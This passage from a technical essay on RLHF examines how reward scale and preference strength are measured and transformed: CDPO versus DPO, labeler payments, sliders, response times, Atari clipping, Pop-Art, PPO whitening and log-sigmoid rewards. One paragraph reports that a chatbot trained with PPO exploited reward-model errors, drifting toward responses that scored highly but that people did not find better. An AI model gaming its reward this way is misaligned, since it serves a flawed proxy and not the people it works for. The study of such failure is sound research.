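This is the best evidence in the paper that the amounts mean something. It also shows that counting wins is usually good enough, at least for models that differ on three prompts. One weakness is that the same people supplied both the payments and the final verdict. Someone who has just typed 5, 1 and 1 may add them up just to be consistent, which would make the payments look better than they are. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

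### Simulated and real training

The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. DPO learned which response in each pair that model scored higher, and CDPO learned the exact difference in score. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. By the reward model's scores, CDPO improved on the starting model by 50% more than DPO did, and it had improved more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after more than 14,000. CDPO's advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences, while the two methods did about equally well on pairs with small ones.

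Here CDPO received noiseless measurements of the same quantity the researchers used to score it, so the result shows how much preference strength could help if someone measured it perfectly. Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would still win with a tenth as much data, but the step counts support about a seventh as much, and only for noiseless labels.

The third experiment used the human payments. On held-out pairs, the researchers checked whether each trained model's implied reward ranked the two responses as the labeler had. They also weighted the pairs by payment, and repeated the comparison with different values of β. The percentages were:

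| β | DPO, unweighted | CDPO, unweighted | DPO, weighted by payment | CDPO, weighted by payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 47.2 | 75.6 |
| 0.1 (main result) | 51.1 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 28.2 |

In the main result, the methods score nearly the same when every pair counts equally, and CDPO is 4 points ahead when pairs with more highly valued improvements count more, as one would hope. But random guessing would score 50% on the unweighted test, so neither model had learned much about which response people prefer, and at a β of 0.25 both did far worse than chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the results as robust across β. CDPO is never behind in the table, but scores that range from 34% to 65% suggest an unstable setup or a small test set, and the paper gives no error bars for this experiment.

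Whitfill and Slocum also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the importance of each difference and sort the improvements into substance and style. With the differences weighted by these ratings, CDPO scored 49.0% and DPO 46.0%. CDPO led 47.2% to 44.8% on substance, but DPO led 66.7% to 55.6% on style. They interpret this as DPO wasting effort on matters of taste. They may be right, but the style figures would also fit six and five correct answers out of nine, a difference of one answer.

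On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4, against 3.8% for DPO, which the paper reports as almost 55% more wins. With 500 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could easily be chance. The two methods scored almost the same on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

### The 56% reduction in error

Whitfill and Slocum also compared the reward gaps implied by each trained model with the payments on held-out pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% smaller than DPO's. They argue that the two errors would have been similar if the payments had added only noise, or if the Bradley-Terry model already captured preference strength.

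That doesn't follow, because CDPO trains on this measure and DPO doesn't. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict small gaps when it is unsure. Suppose the payments have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and both models' gaps correlate with them at 0.3. The model trained on squared error would learn gaps with a standard deviation of 0.3, for an error of 0.91. If the other model's gaps have a standard deviation of 1.4, its error is 2.12. The first error is 57% smaller, although both models contain the same information about strength, and multiplying the second model's rewards by 0.21 would make the errors equal.

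The researchers rescaled the payments to match the standard deviation of Bradley-Terry models. Even if both sets of gaps in this example had a standard deviation of 1, the regression model's error would be 35% smaller. The reported figure therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing which preferences are strong.

A fairer measure would stay the same when a developer multiplies all the rewards by a constant. *ResponseRank* defines one, the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps. Because it uses absolute sizes, it doesn't measure whether a model gets the direction right. Real data don't include the true gaps, but payments could be used in their place.

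Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the normalized payments have a more peaked distribution than the logistic curve, with thinner tails. This argument is weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise in each judgment, which doesn't determine how strengths are distributed across a dataset. That distribution depends on the pairs that someone chose to include.

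### What a stated payment measures

People said how much they would pay for a better response, but did not actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments were broadly similar. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, but the results would be skewed if people exaggerated the value of some kinds of improvement more than others, for instance by naming a high price for safety because it seems the responsible answer.

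The labelers also didn't write the prompts. A labeler who will never take the drug could honestly offer nothing for the correct dose, while one who imagines being the patient might offer a great deal. In the paper, the preferences that matter are those of the model's developer, who may care about a dangerous answer far more than either labeler does. The developer would have to adopt the labelers' values or ask the labelers to guess what the improvement is worth to users.

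Treating the amount as utility assumes that every dollar is worth the same, which is a reasonable approximation for payments of a few cents. But five labelers gave over 25,000 answers, or about 5,000 each. If those answers averaged one dollar, each labeler would have spent $5,000 while earning roughly $15 an hour, so they can't have been treating the amounts as real spending. Whitfill and Slocum suggest trying a fixed total budget in future work. This would force labelers to weigh improvements against each other, and those comparisons are the information the theorem shows to be missing.

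Differences in wealth also make labelers' offers hard to compare. A rich labeler may offer $10 for an improvement that matters less to them than a $1 improvement matters to a poor labeler who offers that amount. Whitfill and Slocum therefore suggest dividing each labeler's payments by that labeler's own standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing.

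The theorem allows one constant for all prompts, but this step divides by a different one for each labeler. Since every training pair has a single labeler, the divisor also varies between prompts. Suppose one labeler gets medical prompts and enters payments of 10, while another gets style prompts and enters payments of 1. If half of each labeler's payments favor the first response and half favor the second, the standard deviations are 10 and 1. After division, every payment has size 1 and the 10-to-1 ratio is lost.

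If the researchers assign prompts at random, the labelers' standard deviations differ mainly because they use money differently, so dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation is a sensible correction. It assumes that everyone cares equally about an improvement of typical size for them. It is also sensitive to outliers. If a labeler enters 1 on 99 pairs and 100 on the last, and prefers the first response about half the time, their standard deviation is about 10. Dividing by it reduces their ordinary payments to 0.1, while the same payments from a colleague who never saw the exceptional pair would stay at about 1.

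Agreement between the labelers was modest, at about 67% on a small separate set. They earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which encourages careful work but also gives them a reason to enter what they expect others to enter.

### Sliders

With a slider, people can report the size of a difference directly, without putting it in terms of money. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare two videos of a robot serving a drink by moving a slider between −1 and 1, where 0 meant no preference and the ends meant a strong one. The researchers assume the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward up to a personal limit, which is some fraction of the largest difference possible for that person. Beyond that limit, the slider stays at the end.

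A slider rating is a direct judgment of strength, like a graded label but with finer steps. In the running example, with 10 as the limit, the medical improvement would get 1 and the stylistic one 0.1, the slider's smallest step. Unlike a payment, the rating has a ceiling, so an improvement worth 100 would also get 1. Raising the limit to 100 would separate it from the medical improvement, but the stylistic one would then round to zero.

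In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, models trained on ten slider answers predicted further slider answers significantly better than models trained on ten choices between "A", "B" and "about equal". As with the 56% figure, that test favors the method trained on the same kind of answer. Participants' ratings of the resulting robot behavior did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found choosing slightly easier than using the slider, and they did not find the slider more expressive. Pilot trials had suggested that the noise in slider positions had a standard deviation of 0.35, over a third of the distance from no preference to a strong one. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their model of how people use the slider may be inaccurate.

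Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge which online videos deserve wide recommendation, uses a similar slider from 0 to 100. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) explains that the platform avoids rating videos one at a time because contributors might overuse the extremes or mean different things by the same number. A mathematics video with rigorous reviewers could get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video on another subject. Comparing two videos reduces this problem, since a strict reviewer is strict about both, but people can still differ in how far they move the slider.

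Tournesol also asks contributors how confident they are, on a separate scale from 0 to 3. This lets them report how strong a preference is separately from how sure they are of it, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has one number for both. For example, a rater could put the slider near the middle for the typo while being certain that it makes an answer worse, then push the slider to the end for the drug dose while reporting some doubt.

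### Gambles between prompts

Choices between gambles measure the kind of utility that policy training needs in theory, and they can compare prompts without money. A developer could offer Ana a choice between one model that always gives the good style answer and the bad medical one, and another that always gives the bad style answer but has a chance p of giving the good medical one. If she is indifferent when p is 0.1, the medical improvement is worth ten times as much to her as the style improvement. Ben wouldn't accept the second model even if p were 1. People only have to choose between models, so a developer could obtain the missing ratio from ordinal answers.

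Experience with gambles over money is discouraging. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani summarize evidence that people's measured attitudes to risk change when they repeat a task and agree poorly across tasks. One study they cite found that several established tasks predicted people's later choices no better than assuming that everyone maximizes expected winnings. In their own tests, standard methods predicted at most 60% of new choices in one dataset and 59% in the other. Gambles over answers, which Whitfill and Slocum mention as an option for future research, may work better or worse.

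### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference, and a computer can record the time without asking anything extra. The common explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate u, the difference in utility, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold a for one option or the other. A more cautious person has a higher threshold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses these consequences of the model:

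P(better) = σ(2·a·u)

average decision time = (a/u)·tanh(a·u)

The term tanh(a·u) is the share of decisions for the better option minus the share for the worse one. Dividing it by the average decision time therefore gives u/a.

This helps with an ambiguity in the Bradley-Terry model, where a careful rater looks like one with strong preferences. Suppose one rater has preference strength u = 1 and decision threshold a = 1, and another has u = 0.5 and a = 2. Both pick the better answer 88% of the time, so Bradley-Terry gives them the same reward gap. But the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 3.05. The ratio u/a is 1 for the first rater and 0.25 for the second, so it correctly ranks their preferences but makes a twofold difference in strength look fourfold. Multiplying the reward gap inferred from choices, 2·a·u, by u/a gives 2u², which doesn't depend on the threshold,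 provided the random fluctuations are equally large for everyone.

Response times are most useful when nearly everyone agrees and further votes add little. In a drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, the average decision time falls from 0.43 at 99% agreement to 0.29 at 99.9%. A hundred timed decisions would reveal this difference if the model were exact. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a general version of this advantage for rewards that are linear in known features. The error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. The paper's experiments used preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends the idea to models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that such adaptation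 isn't always possible from binary choices alone, and that adding response times makes it possible if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

Economists have found a use for response times that needs fewer assumptions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that we can't infer anything about preferences from choices without assuming something about the noise. A person could choose x over y most of the time and still value y more on average, if the occasional choices of y reflect very large differences in its favor. Differences that large should make those choices fast, so slow choices of y rule this explanation out.

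If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose someone chooses x with probability p, where p is above one half. In half of all decisions, the momentary difference in favor of x is at least as large as the true one, and these are the fastest choices of x. They make up a share 1/(2p) of the choices of x, so the slowest of them has the response time that corresponds to the true difference. At p = 0.8, 62.5% of the choices of x are made within that time. A shorter time means a stronger preference, but the method can only rank preferences by strength, not give ratios between them, because the curve relating time to utility is unknown.

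The method predicts choices well. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report 81% accuracy for snack choices in the published version of *Time Will Tell*, and in their own tests the method predicted 76% and 72% of new choices between gambles, compared with 60% and 59% for the standard methods. However, it needs the same person to make the same choice repeatedly, which raters hardly ever do in RLHF.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested how much can be learned about preferences from response times alone. They estimated people's loss aversion, patience and concern for fairness from their slowest decisions, without using what they chose. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on choices. People were also more likely to reverse slow decisions. In a gambling task, the median response time was 2.36 seconds for choices they later reversed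 and 1.4 seconds for choices they repeated.

Those decisions took only a few seconds. A rater who compares two long answers spends most of the time reading, and a slow decision could result from indifference, long answers or careful fact-checking. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that complexity and the size of the stakes also affect response times. If a rater doubles their threshold on medical prompts because mistakes there are serious, the estimate u/a falls by half, so the extra caution makes the preference look weaker.

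*ResponseRank* partly addresses this by comparing response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's decisions. It ranks the decisions in each group by speed and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking, with larger reward gaps for faster decisions. In synthetic tests, it needed only 61–83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry model. The response times in those tests were simulated, and the language-model experiment used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

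Even perfectly measured response times would have the same weakness as choice frequencies, because they depend on how easily a rater notices a difference as well as how much it matters. A rater notices a typo in a second but may need minutes to find a wrong dose, so a reward model that inferred preference strength from speed would treat the typo as the more serious error.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

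All these methods assume that a person has a preference of some definite strength to report. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about their users, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of cases when they had called it "slightly better". The grades therefore partly reflect how firm a preference is, but about a quarter of the strong preferences disappeared or changed direction within days. These figures count only whether the direction stayed the same, so the grades themselves may be even less stable. The study then used only the "much better" pairs to test models.

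*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that many annotations don't express a real preference. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. If the inconsistency were random noise around stable opinions, we would expect it to mostly cancel out in the averages.

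Unreliable answers matter more for payments than for choices. Someone with no real view on a pair can still type an amount, and the squared-error loss treats a careless 5 the same as a considered one. Whitfill and Slocum didn't ask their labelers to price the same improvement twice. A retest would be cheap and would show whether someone who prices one improvement at ten times another still does so a few days later.

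## Clipping and whitening across a batch, from Atari games to PPO

Developers often rescale the reward model's scores during policy training to keep the updates at a manageable size, regardless of how they measure preference strength. The practice comes from research on video games, where its effects are easy to see because the game's score provides a true scale that doesn't have to be inferred from human judgments.

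### Atari rewards of −1, 0 and 1

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from screen images. It estimated the total future reward for each possible move and usually made the move with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) wanted the same network design and training settings to work on seven games whose scores had very different scales, so during training they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. They tested the network on the real scores.

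Larger rewards produce larger prediction errors and therefore larger updates, so a learning rate that suits one game may be far too high for another. Clipping made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven Atari games. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping also removed the difference between large and small rewards, which might hurt the network's play.

The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but each is worth 1 after clipping. Most games give rewards larger than 1, so a clipped network learns to collect as many rewards as it can, whatever their size. In the running example, with both bad answers at 0, clipping would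 turn the good answers' rewards of 10 and 1 into 1 and 1, so training would just count wins.

### Normalizing the learning but not the goal

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards alone and normalizes the numbers the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of those numbers. If g is the output of the network for some input x, the prediction in game points is

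prediction = σ · g(x) + μ

Each time μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the weights of the last layer so that the prediction for every input stays exactly the same. DQN compares moves by their predictions in points, so a ghost can still be worth 64 pellets.

Pop-Art was also better than clipping at keeping update sizes similar across games, which was the purpose of clipping. The researchers compared the typical size of an update in each of 57 games. With the raw rewards, the middle 95% of games covered more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two.

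Pop-Art matched or beat clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 points in its favor, but the mean was 34 because a few games improved enormously. These are some of the raw scores:

| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
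| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

Pong is a useful check because its rewards are already −1 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the agent trained with Pop-Art pursued ghosts.

In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art player learned to shoot a mothership, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. The clipped player ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which scores more over a long game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to heavy discounting of future rewards, which meant that only the next dozen or so seconds mattered to either player. The Star Gunner score, below random play, looks more like a failure to learn than different priorities.

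So clipping can give better results even by the true score. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards regardless of size, and in one of its comparisons clipping had a clearly higher mean score than the alternatives. Later Atari agents mostly switched to smoothly compressing the predicted values, which outperformed Pop-Art, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The argument for clipping based on game design doesn't carry over to chatbots, because nobody designs users' prompts so that the most frequent improvements are also the most valuable.

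The need for some kind of scaling does carry over. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a standard policy-training algorithm, A2C, on a simple game called Catch, with every reward multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. None of these changes which policy is best. The average scores over 12 runs were:

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
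| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary A2C learned only at the middle scale. Adding Pop-Art let it learn when rewards were too large, but not when they were too small, and slightly lowered its score when the scale was already right.

### One scale for each game

A related use of Pop-Art does involve an assumption about value. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learns all 57 games at once, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. Without clipping or normalization, the baseline agents learned nothing on at least half the games.

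Giving each game its own scale prevents games with large scores from dominating the shared network and makes a typical improvement count about equally in every game. This is a reasonable default for games, since there is no natural way to compare a point in Crazy Climber with a point in Bowling. GRPO, a later method for training language models, gives every prompt its own scale. Separate scales are less reasonable for a medical prompt and a style prompt, because a person can say which improvement matters more.

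### One deviation for all prompts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced normalization to training on human preferences in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They trained agents on Atari games, with the on-screen score blacked out, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of short clips. Because the model was fitted only to comparisons, they considered its scale arbitrary and set the standard deviation of its rewards to 0.05. They could equally have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the policy varied), but normalizing the rewards let them reuse their settings for real game scores.

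A Bradley-Terry model sets a reward scale whose unit is the size of people's errors. Changing that unit is harmless as long as every prompt uses the same one.

In the running example, the four answers have rewards of 10, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 4.2. Normalizing shrinks the gaps of 10 and 1 to 2.38 and 0.24 but keeps their ratio at 10 to 1. With β still at 5, policy training now raises the better answer's probability to only 0.62 on the medical prompt and 0.51 on the style prompt. Dividing β by 4.2 as well restores the original 0.88 and 0.55. Normalizing all prompts with the same mean and standard deviation therefore has the same effect as changing β.

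But the choice depends on more than how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's rewards, so a reward model could just as well give the two medical answers 110 and 100. The gaps stay the same, but the pooled deviation rises from 4.2 to 52 because it includes the difference in level between the prompts. Normalization then shrinks both gaps by a further factor of 12, which makes the KL penalty 12 times as strong relative to them. Tuning β afterwards can correct this, but a developer who copies β from another project can't assume it will have the same effect.

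Reward models can differ in scale even when they learn from the same data. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes to reproduce a 2020 OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. On validation data, the scores had an average standard deviation of 1.4 for the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 1.9 for the one with 6.9 billion. They used a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05 for every size, so the penalty was 40% heavier for the smaller model relative to the spread of its scores. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would remove this difference, but it could also remove information, because a wider spread can mean that the larger model is more certain about people's choices.

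### A zero point that matters

OpenAI's early language-model projects handled reward scale differently. The 2019 project, by Ziegler and colleagues, normalized the reward model's scores and also whitened rewards during PPO. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduces that project's learning curves almost exactly. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the trained reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. This shift should not change the trained policy, because it adds the same constant to every score.

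In practice, shifting the reward model's scores can matter, because not every reward comes from that model. Huang and colleagues describe a rule that gives a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that doesn't finish within the length limit, and they suspect that Stiennon and colleagues used it too. The rule is sensible, because the reward model learned to score only complete summaries. But shifting the other scores changes how bad −1 is by comparison, unless the fixed reward is shifted by the same amount. In one of their examples, the starting model's summary scored −3.4 and the human reference −1.7, so an unfinished summary would have earned more than either.

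### Whitening inside PPO

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes two practices that are easy to confuse. In reward normalization, developers estimate a mean and a deviation before PPO starts and keep them constant. In whitening, the program computes a new deviation from every training batch. Huang and colleagues give the code for whitening, which amounts to

whitened reward = (r − mean) / √(variance + 0.00000001) + mean

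The tiny number prevents division by zero. The code adds the mean back for rewards but not for advantages, which PPO whitens separately.

Here r is the reward for a single token (a word or part of a word) rather than for a whole response, because PPO treats each token as a separate action. According to *ppo norm* (2023), every token receives its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Whitening comes after the score and penalty are added, so it divides both by the same number and leaves the trade-off between them unchanged. If the program normalized the score before adding the penalty, a change in the standard deviation would act like a change in β.

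Whitening after the addition also makes a response's total reward depend on its length. Suppose nearly every response in a batch has 50 tokens and a score of 2, and the KL terms are negligible. The rewards for each response are then 49 zeros and a 2, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Whitening turns the 2 into 7.04 and each zero into −0.10. A typical response still gets a total of 2, but a response with the same score gets 3.0 if it is ten tokens shorter and 1.0 if it is ten tokens longer.

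In the reward model's original units, ten extra tokens lower a response's reward by 0.29 points, although no rater expressed a preference for brevity. If the average reward is negative, longer responses gain instead. The effect disappears if all responses have the same number of tokens, because each then receives the same total adjustment.

This may explain why the summarization models that Huang and colleagues trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries than those trained without it. GPT-3.5 also preferred the whitened models' summaries to the human references less often, but at similar lengths the two versions did about equally well. GPT-3.5 generally favored longer summaries, so the lower win rate doesn't show that whitening made the summaries worse. Still, whitening was meant to stabilize training, and it also changed what the models wrote.

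Whitening also discards the unit of the rewards. *Don't throw away your value model!* uses PPO's value model, which predicts future reward, to guide a language model's choice of words after training. The method adds the value model's predictions to actual rewards, but whitening leaves the two in different units. Each batch had its own divisor, and the divisors are unknown once training is over. The researchers turned whitening off when they trained models for two of their tasks, and used an approximation for a chatbot that had been trained with whitening. Pop-Art avoids the problem because it keeps μ and σ, so it can convert its predictions back into points.

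### When the batch is small or the problem is rare

PPO also whitens advantages, usually within each minibatch, the small group of examples used for a single update. In the running example, if the two answers to each prompt are equally likely at first, the advantages are +5 and −5 on the medical prompt and +0.5 and −0.5 on the style prompt. In a large minibatch with both kinds of prompt, dividing all the advantages by the same standard deviation preserves their 10-to-1 ratio.

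In a minibatch that happens to contain only style prompts, the deviation is 0.5 and the advantages become +1 and −1. A minibatch of only medical prompts gives the same result. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average ratio between their whitened advantages is 8.3 in minibatches of eight, 5.0 in minibatches of four and 2.1 in minibatches of two. (This calculation leaves out the subtraction of the mean, which adds further noise.)

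Larger minibatches solve the problem for common prompts but not for rare ones. Suppose only 1% of prompts are medical and each minibatch has 32 examples. Most minibatches contain no medical prompt, so their style advantages become +1 and −1. When a medical prompt does appear, its large advantage raises the minibatch's standard deviation, which reduces the prompt's weight. The average ratio is then 5.3 instead of 10. Whitening in small minibatches therefore makes rare serious errors count for less just because they are rare.

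The standard deviation also changes as the policy improves. Suppose training has raised the better answer's probability to 0.99 on the medical prompt and 0.55 on the style prompt. Nearly all medical answers are now good and have advantages close to zero. The standard deviation of all the advantages falls from 3.6 to 0.8, so a given difference in style produces an update 4.5 times as large as at the start. This can be useful, since it keeps the model learning after it has fixed the worst errors. But if the KL penalty is a separate term that whitening doesn't rescale, the penalty becomes 4.5 times weaker relative to the rewards, and the policy moves further to improve style than is justified by the original rewards.

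The evidence that advantage whitening helps is mixed. Earlier research on games found no significant improvement from it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports that the PPO code in TRL, a widely used RLHF library, whitens advantages, and describes this as important. The paper proposes a different training method with no obvious equivalent to whitening, and suggests that finding one might improve results significantly.

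### Normalizing and then clipping

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, combined normalization with the older Atari practice. Their formula is

new reward = clip((r − mean) / deviation, −δ, δ)

where clip replaces anything outside the range from −δ to δ with the nearest end of the range. With the pooled mean and deviation of the running example, different limits give these gaps:

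| Limit δ | Medical gap | Style gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.38 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.24 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | infinite |

Clipping does not always favor weak preferences, even though it cuts off large values. A limit of 0.3 erases the weak style preference because both style answers lie more than 0.3 standard deviations below the pooled mean. Both therefore get −0.3, and training favors neither. The medical answers still get different rewards because the good one is above the mean and the bad one is below it.

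As with square roots, the effect of clipping depends on where zero is, and comparisons don't determine that. If the rewards for each prompt's two answers were centered on zero, at 5 and −5 for the medical prompt and 0.5 and −0.5 for the style prompt, clipping to between −1 and 1 would reduce the medical gap from 10 to 2 and leave the style gap at 1.

Zheng and colleagues used clipping because, when they ran PPO without such constraints, their chatbot drifted toward response patterns that the reward model scored very highly but that people and GPT-4 did not find better. A few responses got extreme scores. Clipping limits what a policy can gain from scoring errors, and it assumes that an extreme score is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of a very strong preference.

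That assumption is plausible for very high scores, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. It is less plausible for very low scores, because training doesn't push a policy toward them. Limiting only high scores would still guard against exploitation of the reward model's errors, without scoring an answer that recommends a lethal dose like an ordinary bad answer.

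Their experiments used a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of helpful and harmful requests. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without clipping, made little difference to training, although earlier research outside language models had found such scaling useful. A roughly constant divisor could explain this result. Normalizing and clipping rewards made training more stable. Looser clipping limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but the researchers warn that higher rewards did not mean better responses.

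Even the strict limit of 0.3 seemed only to delay the collapse, since the warning signs kept rising. Clipping advantages worked about as well as clipping rewards but was harder to tune. Some combinations of these two methods with other kinds of clipping also conflicted. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting only the reward, with a loose limit and a separate constraint on the policy. They tracked rewards, KL divergence, response length and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about its own text). These metrics show whether training is stable, but not whether the model still gives more weight to stronger preferences.

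PPO-max normalizes each batch of rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, clips the results, and then adds the KL penalty. These statistics are steadier than those of a single batch, but they still change during training. If the recorded standard deviation halves, the difference between any two rewards that stay within the clipping limit doubles, while the KL penalty stays the same.

The order of these steps also makes published penalties hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical at a weight of 0.05, and contrast this with Anthropic, which had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Different units may explain part of the disagreement. If the rewards are divided by 4.2 before the penalty is applied, a weight of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.21 on the original scale.

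## The log-sigmoid transformation and other rewards that level off

Clipping treats all rewards beyond a fixed limit as equal. Several researchers prefer a smooth curve, on which each further gain in reward counts for less than the one before. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue for such a curve because Bradley-Terry rewards are log-odds rather than utilities. Equal increases in log-odds need not be equally valuable to a person.

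### Deriving a reward from a goal

Wang and colleagues begin with what training should produce. Suppose each response either is good enough or isn't, and the developer wants the starting policy's responses without the inadequate ones. A slow way to get them would be to generate responses from π0, ask a rater about each one, and throw away those the rater rejects. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each surviving response is proportional to

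π0(y) · P(good | y)

Policy training with a KL penalty leads to probabilities proportional to π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β), where u is the reward used in training. With β at 1, the two expressions match if

u(y) = log P(good | y)

A smaller β makes the goal stricter. At β = 1/2, for example, the policy matches the distribution of responses that would remain if two independent raters both had to approve each one.

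Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability of that at σ(r − r_ref), so the reward becomes

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, which would otherwise shift the point where the curve bends.

They illustrate the curve with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If both start out equally likely and β is 1, training on raw rewards makes the second about 10 times as likely as the first. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. For low-scoring responses, the two rewards have nearly the same effect. Going from a 1% to a 10% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's relative probability by 11 with raw rewards and by 10 with transformed ones.

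The transformation therefore assumes that value rises almost one-for-one with log-odds while a response is well below the reference, and hardly rises once it is well above. An extra point of raw reward adds 0.92 to u between 3 and 2 points below the reference, 0.38 over the first point above it, and 0.08 between 2 and 3 points above it. This shape comes from the definition of "good" rather than from measurement. Like the Bradley-Terry model, the transformation also doesn't account for how much a preference matters, since u depends only on how often a response beats its reference.

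### Where "good enough" begins

The choice of reference determines where the curve bends. In the running example, suppose the reward model has learned the true gaps of 10 and 1. The transformed gaps depend on which response to each prompt the developer uses as the reference:

| Reference reward | Medical gap | Style gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That of the good answer | 9.3 | 0.62 | 15 |
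| Halfway between the two answers | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| That of the bad answer | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.8 |

When the reference is halfway, the transformation exactly halves every gap, and a developer can undo this by halving β. A higher reference exaggerates the medical improvement relative to the stylistic one, and a lower reference nearly erases the difference. The same formula can therefore encode quite different beliefs about preference strength, depending on the reference.

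Wang and colleagues advise setting the reference at a response that is good, that the model can achieve, and that falls where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. Their default is the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses to the prompt. For harmlessness they used variations on "I can't answer that", because a refusal is harmless enough. These choices are sensible, but they make a single number account for what people want, what the model can do, and the reward model's errors.

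### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

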